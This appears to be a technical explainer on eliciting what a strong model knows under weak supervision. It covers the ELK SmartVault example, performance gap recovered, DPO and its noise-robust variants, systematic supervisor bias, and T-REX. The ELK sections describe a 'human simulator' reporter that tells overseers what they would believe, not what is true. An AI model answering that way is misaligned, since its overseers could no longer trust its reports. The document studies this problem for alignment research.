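# Learning from comparisons to elicit what a model knows when its supervisor is weak

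## Weak supervisors, latent knowledge and learning from comparisons

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and it acquires facts and skills in the process. People then adapt it by writing example answers for it to copy, rating its answers, or marking which of two answers is better. This adaptation depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and for some tasks they cannot. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the user's instructions.

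A weak supervisor is a person or smaller model whose labels, ratings or demonstrations are less accurate than the model trained on them could be. That more capable model is the strong student. Its latent knowledge is what it has learned and could report, but might not report after training on the supervisor's judgements.

The simplest way to use a weak supervisor is direct imitation, which trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels or demonstrations. For text, this usually means supervised finetuning (SFT), which further trains a pretrained model on example answers. Alternatively, the supervisor can provide only comparisons. A comparison, or preference pair, is two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). The hope is that the student learns fewer of the supervisor's errors from rankings than from labels.

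### The diamond and the camera

The standard illustration of latent knowledge comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The report describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera images and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge from the predicted images whether the outcome is good. A model learns to predict those judgements, and a search procedure selects actions whose predicted images people would judge favourably.

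The people see only the images. After a sequence of actions too complicated for them to follow, the camera might show a diamond because the diamond is still there, or because the plan put a fake on the pedestal or fed the camera a false image. The predictor forecast the picture correctly in both cases, so it must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. More cameras would make tampering harder, but researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not want safety to depend on whether the owner's sensors could keep up with the vault's plans. ARC's later note, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes the same task as distinguishing cases where the diamond remains from cases where it only appears to.

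An obvious remedy is to ask the system. The owner gives the predictor a second output, which the 2021 report calls the reporter. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People train it on easy cases, where they are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in hard ones.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms, and so reports what the human should believe. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude, and reports that. On easy cases the two give the same answers and therefore have the same loss, the quantity that training reduces. They differ only when a theft is well hidden, where the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone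 and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical camera images, one with the diamond in place and one with it stolen, in which the human simulator gives the same answer.

If the direct translator and the human simulator would otherwise fit the labels equally well, mistakes in the labels can make training favour the human simulator. Suppose a person labels 1,000 clips and gets ten wrong because glare on the glass looks like an empty pedestal. The direct translator answers those ten clips differently and incurs a loss on each, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and incurs none. Errors caused by glare are systematic, meaning that they follow a learnable pattern, as are errors caused by a supervisor's liking for confident answers. Random errors, such as slips of the finger, are unrelated to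 the content of the answers and average out over many labels. Christiano and colleagues conclude that any systematic error could in principle give the human simulator its advantage. They estimate that if 10,000 examples suffice to train an honest reporter, training can tolerate a label error rate significantly below one in 10,000.

With better supervisors, the problem arises only in harder cases, but it doesn't go away. The 2021 report first considers a person who operates the vault, deliberately tampers with the camera and then supplies the correct label. It then considers a person with AI assistants that extend human understanding. For each, it describes a reporter that reasons as well as the best-informed human could and still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows. These worst-case arguments establish that a training method can fail in this way. The report acknowledges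 that nobody knows which reporter ordinary training would find, and answering that question requires experiments.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues proposed an experiment that needs no superhuman model, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger model is the student. They argue that the result can't be known in advance. The student might learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the errors, which would make it a form of human simulator. But a pretrained student may already represent the task well, and then the weak labels only need to elicit what it has learned.

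Their measure of the outcome is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares three models on the same correctly labelled test:

PGR = (weakly supervised student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%. If the same student scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has closed 15 of the 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that scores 58% has a PGR of −0.1. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, direct imitation should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, with a PGR of zero. Any gain under direct imitation therefore depends on the student failing to fit some of its training labels.

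Performance gap recovered (PGR) becomes erratic when its denominator, the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, is small. With a supervisor at 70.0% and a ceiling of 70.1%, a student at 71.0% has a PGR of 1,000% for a gain of one point. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, report values as far apart as 1537.5% and −1315.4%. PGR should therefore be reported with the underlying accuracies.

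### From preference pairs to a trained model

If exact imitation rewards copying errors, one response is to stop requiring it. An appendix to the 2021 ARC report suggests comparing each answer with an alternative. The answer gets a loss of 1 if people find it unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer that differs from the human's in some arbitrary way then gets a loss of 0. The report also describes a limitation. If the reporter gave a 10% probability that the diamond would stay in the room, and it did stay, it is unclear whether people would call that forecast unambiguously worse than one of 90%.

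Learning from comparisons was already an established technique by then. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and the contractors picked the better clip. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip. Reinforcement learning tries to increase a numerical score called a reward, and the researchers had no obvious way to write one down for these behaviours.

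*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for training language models from comparisons, which normally starts with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The developers first sample two answers to each prompt from the SFT model, and labellers mark one as chosen and the other as rejected.

The second step is to fit a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

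P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y to the prompt, and σ, the sigmoid or logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and about 1.31 when the rejected answer does, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly.

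The formula implies that supervisors' mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference in quality grows, but real people sometimes misjudge easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues therefore built a 10% chance of a random response into their 2017 version. This accounts for random errors but not systematic ones.

The third step is to optimise the policy, the model in its role as a producer of answers. Training raises the average reward of its answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

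average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, π is the policy in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from answers that the starting model tends to produce, and its scores become unreliable on other answers. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off in setting β. If β is too high, the policy stays close to the SFT model and learns little, but if β is too low, the policy drifts far away and exploits flaws in the reward. Raising a learned reward so far that true quality falls is called overoptimisation.

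This objective has an exact solution, which shows how strongly a learned reward acts on the policy:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Under the best policy π*, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β, then divided by Z(x), a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the odds of the first over the second are multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A one-point error in either answer's reward shifts the odds by the same factor.

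Rafailov and colleagues used the solution to remove the separate reward model. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term with Z(x) drops out. What remains is a loss that trains the language model directly on preference pairs, the method known as direct preference optimisation (DPO):

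L = −average of log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

- The average runs over the dataset of prompts x with their chosen answers y⁺ and rejected answers y⁻.
- The ratio π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) measures how much likelier the chosen answer has become since the start of training. The logarithm of this ratio, times β, is the implicit reward of the answer.
- The ratio for y⁻ does the same for the rejected answer, and the loss subtracts its implicit reward.
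- β converts changes in probability into reward. It plays the same part as in the penalty above.
- The function σ turns the difference into the probability that the chosen answer wins, and −log σ makes the loss small when that probability is high.

When training starts, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the implicit rewards become 0.069 and −0.069, the predicted probability of the correct ranking rises to 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

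The loss has no separate penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the frozen copy inside the ratios imposes the penalty implicitly. For weak supervision, it matters that the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. The loss can therefore fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

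### Why comparisons might carry fewer errors

Part of the case for comparisons is that judging is often easier than producing. A person who could not control a many-jointed robot can still see which of two clips looks more like a backflip. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made it an explicit assumption of their research programme that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, a supervisor can train a model on tasks the supervisor could not perform. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that, in some domains, comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

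Leike and colleagues name an exception: questions with very few possible answers, such as yes or no, where choosing between the answers is the same task as answering the question. The question about the diamond is a yes-or-no question, so the advantage disappears in the example that motivates the search for latent knowledge. Leike and colleagues argue that the advantage returns if the supervisor also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to write. For the vault, a person would have to be able to detect the explanation's faults.

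Rankings also indicate a direction of improvement, so a model that learns from them isn't limited to the quality of the best example. Direct imitation reaches its lowest loss when the student produces the demonstrator's answers at the demonstrator's own rates, mistakes included. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its replies. Leike and colleagues expect that a system trained to follow demonstrations will typically not become strongly superhuman. If a supervisor instead ranks a proof with one gap above a proof with three, and that above a proof with five, a reward model can learn that fewer gaps are better and give its highest score to a proof with none, even though the data contained no such proof. But the reward model may learn the wrong direction if something else varies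 along with quality. If the better proofs were also shorter, it could learn to give shorter proofs higher scores, and a policy trained on it would tend towards writing nothing.

The remaining argument is that errors shared by both answers cancel. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions produce identical preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. DPO's missing Z(x) is an instance of this. Two such reward functions also lead to the same best policy under the penalised objective. If a supervisor is too harsh about one prompt and too lenient about another, ranking answers within each prompt removes both errors. This doesn't help when the supervisor compares answers to different prompts.

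A reward model trained on comparisons still learns to imitate its supervisor's judgments. In the experiments of Le and colleagues, a weak model supplies the preferences as probabilities. If the weak model gives answer A a probability q of being better and the student gives it p, the loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. A student that fits perfectly has therefore copied the weak model's preferences, including the wrong ones. In the vault example, a person who compares two plans by their camera images will prefer a plan that steals the diamond and leaves a sharp picture over one that protects it and leaves a blurred picture, so a reward model trained on such choices learns to score plans by their pictures.

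### Which biases cancel and which survive

Suppose a supervisor's score for an answer is the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias attached to the question and a bias attached to the answer. In an example with invented numbers, answers A and B to the same question have true qualities of 0.7 and 0.5.

| Supervisor's bias | Score of A | Score of B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.5 | A above B |
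| Strictness of −0.3 on the question | 0.4 | 0.2 | A above B |
| The same strictness, and a liking for B's confident tone worth +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | B above A |
| The same strictness, and a confident tone in both answers, worth +0.3 each | 0.7 | 0.5 | A above B |

The supervisor's strictness makes the scores wrong but doesn't change their order. A student trained to reproduce the scores would learn to underrate both answers by 0.3. If the supervisor accepts only answers that score 0.5 or more, a student trained on "accept" and "reject" would learn to reject two answers that deserve to pass. The comparison still ranks A first, with the correct margin of 0.2.

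The liking for a confident tone behaves differently because it can raise the score of only one answer. It cancels when both answers have the same tone. When only B sounds confident, the order stays the same as long as the bonus is below the true margin of 0.2. A bonus of 0.1 would shrink the margin to 0.1, and a bonus of 0.3 would reverse the order. This bias is therefore most likely to affect the ranking of pairs that are close in quality and pairs in which the worse answer is more persuasive. Experimenters have found that the second kind of pair also misleads human evaluators.

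More data helps only with random errors. If the scores are used as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, a supervisor who is strict but has no tone bias prefers A in 55% of comparisons, so 45% of the labels are wrong. A reward model fitted to many such labels still recovers the true margin of 0.2, because the random errors average out. Formal results on label noise give the exact conditions for this. With the tone bias, the supervisor prefers B in 52.5% of comparisons, and more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong margin, −0.1.

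Optimisation magnifies whatever margin the reward model has learned. Suppose a policy has only two possible answers, A and B, which start out equally likely, and β is 0.05. With the correct margin of 0.2, the best policy gives A 98% of the time, far more often than the supervisor preferred it. With the reversed margin of −0.1, the best policy gives B 88% of the time, whereas a student that directly imitated the supervisor's choices would have given B only 52.5% of the time.

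## What can be proved about noisy comparisons

### Random flips

Suppose a careful supervisor would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and slips reverse each recorded comparison with probability e, whatever the two answers contain. The recorded comparisons then favour A at the rate

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better answer already loses some comparisons, and flips add further errors. Since q = (1 − 2e)p + e, we have q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). As long as e is below one half, q is on the same side of one half as p, so flips shrink the majority but don't change which answer wins more often. If A wins 80% of comparisons without flips (p = 0.8) and 20% of the labels are flipped (e = 0.2), A wins 68% with them (q = 0.68). A reward model learns its margin from the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which fall from 1.39 to 0.75. If A and B start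 out equally likely and β is 0.5, the best policy then gives A 82% of the time instead of 94%.

Flips shrink large margins the most. At e = 0.2, no answer can win more than 80% of the recorded comparisons, so an answer that would win 99% of the time without flips has a margin of 1.35 instead of 4.60. Flips also mean that the margins no longer add. If A truly leads B by 1.39 and B leads C by 1.39, A should lead C by 2.77, but the leads calculated from the flipped comparisons are 0.75, 0.75 and 1.18. No three scores reproduce all of these leads, so ordinary training gets the sizes of some differences wrong even with unlimited data.

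Flips also raise the number of comparisons needed to find the right order, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². This factor is 2.8 at e = 0.2, 25 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.45.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a generalization guarantee for a family of training losses that includes DPO. They model a language model's internal representations of prompts as two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, with a different correct response for each cluster. A fraction e of the training comparisons, the flip rate, have the wrong label. Training runs for a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model misranks an exponentially small share of new pairs at any flip rate up to a threshold just below one half. The gap between the threshold and one half shrinks roughly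 as √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons. For looser clusters, N must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tight the clusters are.

Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express or reject a particular behaviour, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy withstood more label flipping for a behaviour whose two kinds of statement lay far apart in the model's representations than for one whose statements lay closer together. Of three models, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated the statements least and was the least robust to flipped labels. This gives some reason to expect a strong student to tolerate a weak supervisor's random errors, although three models from one family are a small sample.

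### Conservative and robust DPO

A developer who knows the flip rate can change the loss to allow for it. Let z be the implicit reward of the answer labelled as chosen minus that of the answer labelled as rejected. DPO's loss for the pair is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and ℓ(−z) is the loss the pair would have had with the opposite label. The two standard corrections are:

Conservative DPO: (1 − e) ℓ(z) + e ℓ(−z)

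Robust DPO: [(1 − e) ℓ(z) − e ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e)

Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − e instead of as certain. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes it as a heuristic. The method suits a dataset in which one answer in each pair is clearly better and labellers make mistakes at rate e. If a pair has only one label, ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin. Conservative DPO discourages extreme confidence because its loss is lowest at a finite margin, which is 1.39 when e is 0.2.

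Conservative DPO doesn't undo the flips, however. If a pair has many labels and 68% of them favour A, it learns a probability of 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.2 = 0.61. The margin is then 0.44, further from the true 1.39 than the uncorrected 0.75.

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels. A label is correct with probability 1 − e, which gives the loss above, and wrong with probability e, which swaps z and −z in that loss. In the average, weighted by these probabilities, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel and the coefficient of ℓ(z) is [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e) = 1, so the average equals the loss on clean labels. In the example, robust DPO recovers the original preference, (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8.

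The correction assumes that every pair has the same flip rate and that the developer knows it. A developer who assumes 0.3 when the true rate is 0.2 would recover a preference of 0.95, with a margin of 2.94. At an assumed rate of 0.35, the recovered preference would be 1.1, which is not a valid probability, and the loss would have no minimum. Even with the right rate, the loss on a pair with a single label has no lower limit, because −e ℓ(−z) keeps falling as z grows. The cancellation works only on average over many similar pairs, so training a flexible model also requires some constraint, such as a limited number of steps, to keep margins from growing indefinitely.

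The flip rate usually can't be estimated from the comparisons alone. If 68% of recorded comparisons favor one option, the true preference could be 68% with no flips, 80% with a flip rate of 20%, or 95% with a flip rate of 30%. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating the flip rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy trained with robust DPO falls short of the best one, and flipped labels multiply that bound by a factor. Experimental results on how much the corrections help are mixed. The paper reports significantly higher win rates for robust DPO than for the ordinary and conservative versions, both on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Zhang and colleagues applied the same corrections to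 reward models based on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. With 20% of labels flipped, average accuracy was 67.8% for ordinary training, 69.9% for the conservative loss and 70.0% for the robust one. With 40% flipped, both corrections did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 61.9% and 62.3% against 62.8%. At that rate the two terms of robust DPO have weights of 3 and −2, so chance variation in the labels has a much larger effect, which may partly explain the result.

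### Losses that need no flip rate

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the need for a flip rate by using a symmetric loss, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−z), for which K is 1. Averaged over random flips, a symmetric loss becomes

(1 − e) ℓ(z) + e ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e) ℓ(z) + eK

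Flipping labels multiplies the average loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so whichever reward function has the lowest average loss on clean labels also has the lowest on labels with flips.

The flip rate may also depend on whether the better answer came first or second, for instance because labellers favour the first answer they read. Nishimori and colleagues argue that the average of the two rates can replace both, since swapping two answers also reverses the label. This is safe if the developer randomises the order of the answers, so that either rate can apply to any pair.

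They also prove that a reward function that ranks all answers correctly is enough for policy improvement, meaning that the optimised policy has a higher average true reward than the starting model. The proof assumes unlimited data that cover every pair of answers. It doesn't guarantee correct margins, which are the differences in reward between answers. If one answer beats another in 55% of comparisons, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin between them grows, so two nearly equal answers can end up with very different rewards.

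Ordinary DPO's logistic loss would also find the right order for a pair given unlimited labels, so the sigmoid loss's practical advantage is with limited data. When a flipped label contradicts what the model has learned, the logistic loss can grow without limit and change the model strongly. The sigmoid loss can't exceed 1, and the label's effect on the model shrinks as the contradiction grows. Nishimori and colleagues tested reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where higher digits had higher rewards. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% under the logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% under the sigmoid loss. Training went through the same pairs 100 times, so the network had ample opportunity to memorise the flipped labels.

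They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged how often its answers beat reference answers. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Loss | Anthropic, no added flips | Anthropic, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
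| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss was ahead even without added flips, perhaps because the original datasets already contain errors or because the shared training settings suited it. In their appendix, Nishimori and colleagues print the second term of robust DPO with a plus sign, although their proof has the correct minus sign. The plus sign would make the loss conservative DPO multiplied by a constant, so if the experiments used it, the robust DPO row does not show results for robust DPO.

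### Systematic errors fit the data

All of these methods assume that errors are unrelated to the content of the answers. Nishimori and colleagues list this as a limitation, but the assumption fails in one of their motivating examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. If GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of pairs, this annotator mislabels the other 20%, the same share as random flips at e = 0.2. But the flip rate is zero for the pairs that GPT-4 should win and one for the rest, which is outside the range the theorem allows. A reward model can fit every label by rewarding whatever distinguishes GPT-4's writing, and it will then misrank every pair in which GPT-3.5's answer was better.

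Corrections for random flips can make this worse. Given the true average error rate of 20%, robust DPO would treat unanimous labels as evidence of a preference even stronger than unanimity. Filtering has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues train two reward models, each on low-loss pairs selected by the other. This removes many random flips, because a flipped label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. The GPT-4 annotator's mistakes follow the pattern, so they would have a low loss and the filter would tend to keep them.

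The problem doesn't depend on the choice of loss. Suppose an answer's true reward is r(y), and a supervisor adds a bias b(y) that depends on features of the answer, such as its tone. The supervisor prefers A to B with probability

σ( [r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)] )

Define another reward, r′(y) = r(y) + b(y). For every pair, an unbiased supervisor whose true reward is r′ would prefer A with the same probability as the biased supervisor. Any dataset is therefore equally likely under both descriptions. No loss, estimator or quantity of comparisons can show whether the supervisor wrongly favours a confident tone or such a tone makes an answer better. Comparisons can determine only the sum r + b, up to a constant for each prompt.

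When a supervisor is biased, more comparisons make a developer more confident in the wrong reward. In the earlier example, the supervisor liked a confident tone and so preferred B, the worse answer, 52.5% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of that rate is about five percentage points, so a developer couldn't tell which answer the supervisor preferred. With 10,000 comparisons, it is half a point, so the developer could confidently but wrongly rank B higher.

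Pessimism about the reward model doesn't solve this either. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that maximises the worst-case improvement over a family of reward models that are sufficiently consistent with the preference data. With 100 comparisons, such a family could include both the correct reward and the biased one. But the correct reward predicts that A wins 55% of the time, and A actually wins 47.5%, so with 10,000 comparisons a strict test of consistency would exclude it. This kind of pessimism protects against having too few comparisons, and collecting more removes the protection.

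### Information that separates bias from quality

Trusted labels can distinguish r from r + b if they include pairs in which the supervisor's bias favours the worse response. The 5% sample that Zhang and colleagues propose for estimating flip rates could do this, provided the second set of labellers doesn't share the bias. A developer would also have to look for patterns in the disagreements, because the average disagreement rate is the same for the GPT-4 annotator as for labels flipped at random 20% of the time.

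A developer could also use controlled pairs, writing the same answer in a confident tone and in a plain one and asking the supervisor to compare them. With the bias of 0.3 in the example, the supervisor would choose the confident version 57% of the time. This measures the effect of tone directly, but the developer can count that effect as an error only if they already know that tone shouldn't matter. That is harder to judge for a feature such as length, which sometimes makes an answer more useful.

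The extra information can also concern the supervisors. Two examples are discussed later: a theorem on pairs of weak teachers uses knowledge of which teacher is better, and the theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened covers what can be recovered if we know what they saw. Finally, the student may have information from pretraining. If it already represents the relevant features, even imperfect supervision might be enough to select the right one.

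### Eliciting pretrained features

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a result of this last kind for a simplified student. The student learns from a weak model's numerical rewards, so the theorem is about eliciting latent knowledge, not about any advantage of comparisons.

They represent each prompt and answer together as a vector x with d random components. The true reward is a sum over several tasks, and each task k depends on x only through its position along one direction, θₖ:

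r*(x) = r₁*(θ₁ · x) + r₂*(θ₂ · x) + … + r_K*(θ_K · x)

One of these tasks is the target, and the student has to find its direction.

- **The weak model** is a small two-layer neural network that specialises in the target task. All of its neurons, the units that each respond to one direction in the input, already point almost exactly along the target direction, and its output is close to the true reward for that task.
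- **The strong model** is a larger two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has taught it a subspace, a smaller set of s dimensions, that contains the target direction, but it doesn't know which direction within the subspace is correct. This is its latent knowledge.
- **The training inputs** come from the strong model itself, and nearly all of them lie in the target subspace.

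At each step the strong model generates an input and the weak model scores it. The algorithm clips the score to a small range, replaces the clipped score z with z·exp(z), and adjusts the strong model's neurons. Awano and Suzuki study rewards whose direction is hard to detect by simple correlation. The replacement helps because z·exp(z) expands to z + z² + …, and the direction is easier to detect from the squared term.

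They prove that, with high probability, a constant fraction of the neurons for the target task align closely with the right direction after about s^(3/2) steps, up to logarithmic factors. The number of steps depends on s, not on the full dimension d, because the student searches only the subspace it knows from pretraining. The student also largely keeps its features for other tasks, provided those tasks' neurons overlap little with the target subspace and the tasks either have enough neurons or carry little enough weight in the reward.

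Awano and Suzuki compare this with supervised finetuning on inputs drawn from all d dimensions, with noisy but unbiased labels from the true target reward. They prove that under this finetuning, neurons for sufficiently similar tasks drift towards the target direction and lose their original features. The finetuned student has the better teacher, so the weakly supervised student's advantage comes from its choice of inputs and the transformed scores. Finetuning on inputs from the target subspace would be a closer comparison.

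A simulation with d = 1,024, s = 128 and two tasks agreed with the theory. After 10,000 steps of weak supervision, the target neurons with suitable starting values reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and the other task's neurons kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction. After 20 million steps of finetuning, the target neurons had still not converged, while the other task's neurons had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

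Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its teacher because it keeps abilities in other tasks that the specialised teacher never had. They don't show that it becomes more accurate on the target task, which is what performance gap recovered measures. The theorem requires the weak model's errors to be no larger than about 1/√s (0.09 in the simulation), and its bound on the student's alignment error is never smaller than those errors. The analysis covers only the directions of the neurons, not the final layer that combines them into a reward, and the proof requires a target reward that is the same for x and −x.

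The theorem also doesn't remove the ambiguity about systematic error. Suppose the weak model has learned a direction that mixes quality with a confident tone, and that this direction lies in the subspace the student has already learned. If we relabel that direction as the target, the same assumptions hold, and the same proof shows that the student learns the biased direction efficiently. Pretraining could help if tone lay outside the subspace, because the student's inputs would then hardly vary in tone and the weak model's bias toward a confident tone would have little effect on the scores. However, Awano and Suzuki don't prove this for large biases.

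Even a student that finds nearly the right features can produce a bad policy. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, point out that a policy's value depends on reward errors in the regions that optimisation makes more likely. Suppose all answers deserve the same reward, but a reward model overrates one answer in a thousand by one point. Its average error is only 0.001, but with β at 0.1, the best policy under this model gives that answer 96% of the time.

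*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student without any pretraining can outperform its teacher simply because it is larger, though only within certain limits. So a student beating its supervisor in an experiment doesn't by itself show that training elicited latent knowledge. Real students may also lose their pretrained features. Le and colleagues found that students trained on weak preference labels could do well on familiar data but fail on other preference datasets, and found evidence that training had shifted their representations towards features specific to the original data.

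## Ranking poor demonstrations to outperform the demonstrator

Four years before Burns and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning researchers had used rankings to outperform a weak demonstrator, with small neural networks instead of pretrained language models. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which takes a few poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best, learns a reward that accounts for the ranking, and trains a policy to maximise that reward. Earlier methods that learned from ranked demonstrations relied on hand-chosen features, but T-REX could learn from the pixels of Atari games.

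### T-REX

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score and recorded it playing 12 times, at successive stages of its early training. They ranked the recordings by score. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, so for most games they took 6,000 pairs of short clips from the recordings and gave each clip the rank of its recording. They then trained a reward network with the same Bradley–Terry loss used in reward models for text. The network gives every screen a number, and a clip's reward is the sum over its screens. They hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them off the screen.

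The researchers compared T-REX with two imitation methods. One infers the demonstrator's actions from the recording and copies them. The other, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. T-REX beat both methods in seven of the eight games, and it also beat the best demonstration in seven. The researchers then repeated the experiment with rankings from crowd workers, who watched pairs of recordings and picked the better player. A majority of six votes determined the ranking of each pair.

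| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd workers' ranking | Crowd workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 79.6% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80.4% |
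| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 84.7% |

These scores flatter the method somewhat, because each is the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires the true score.

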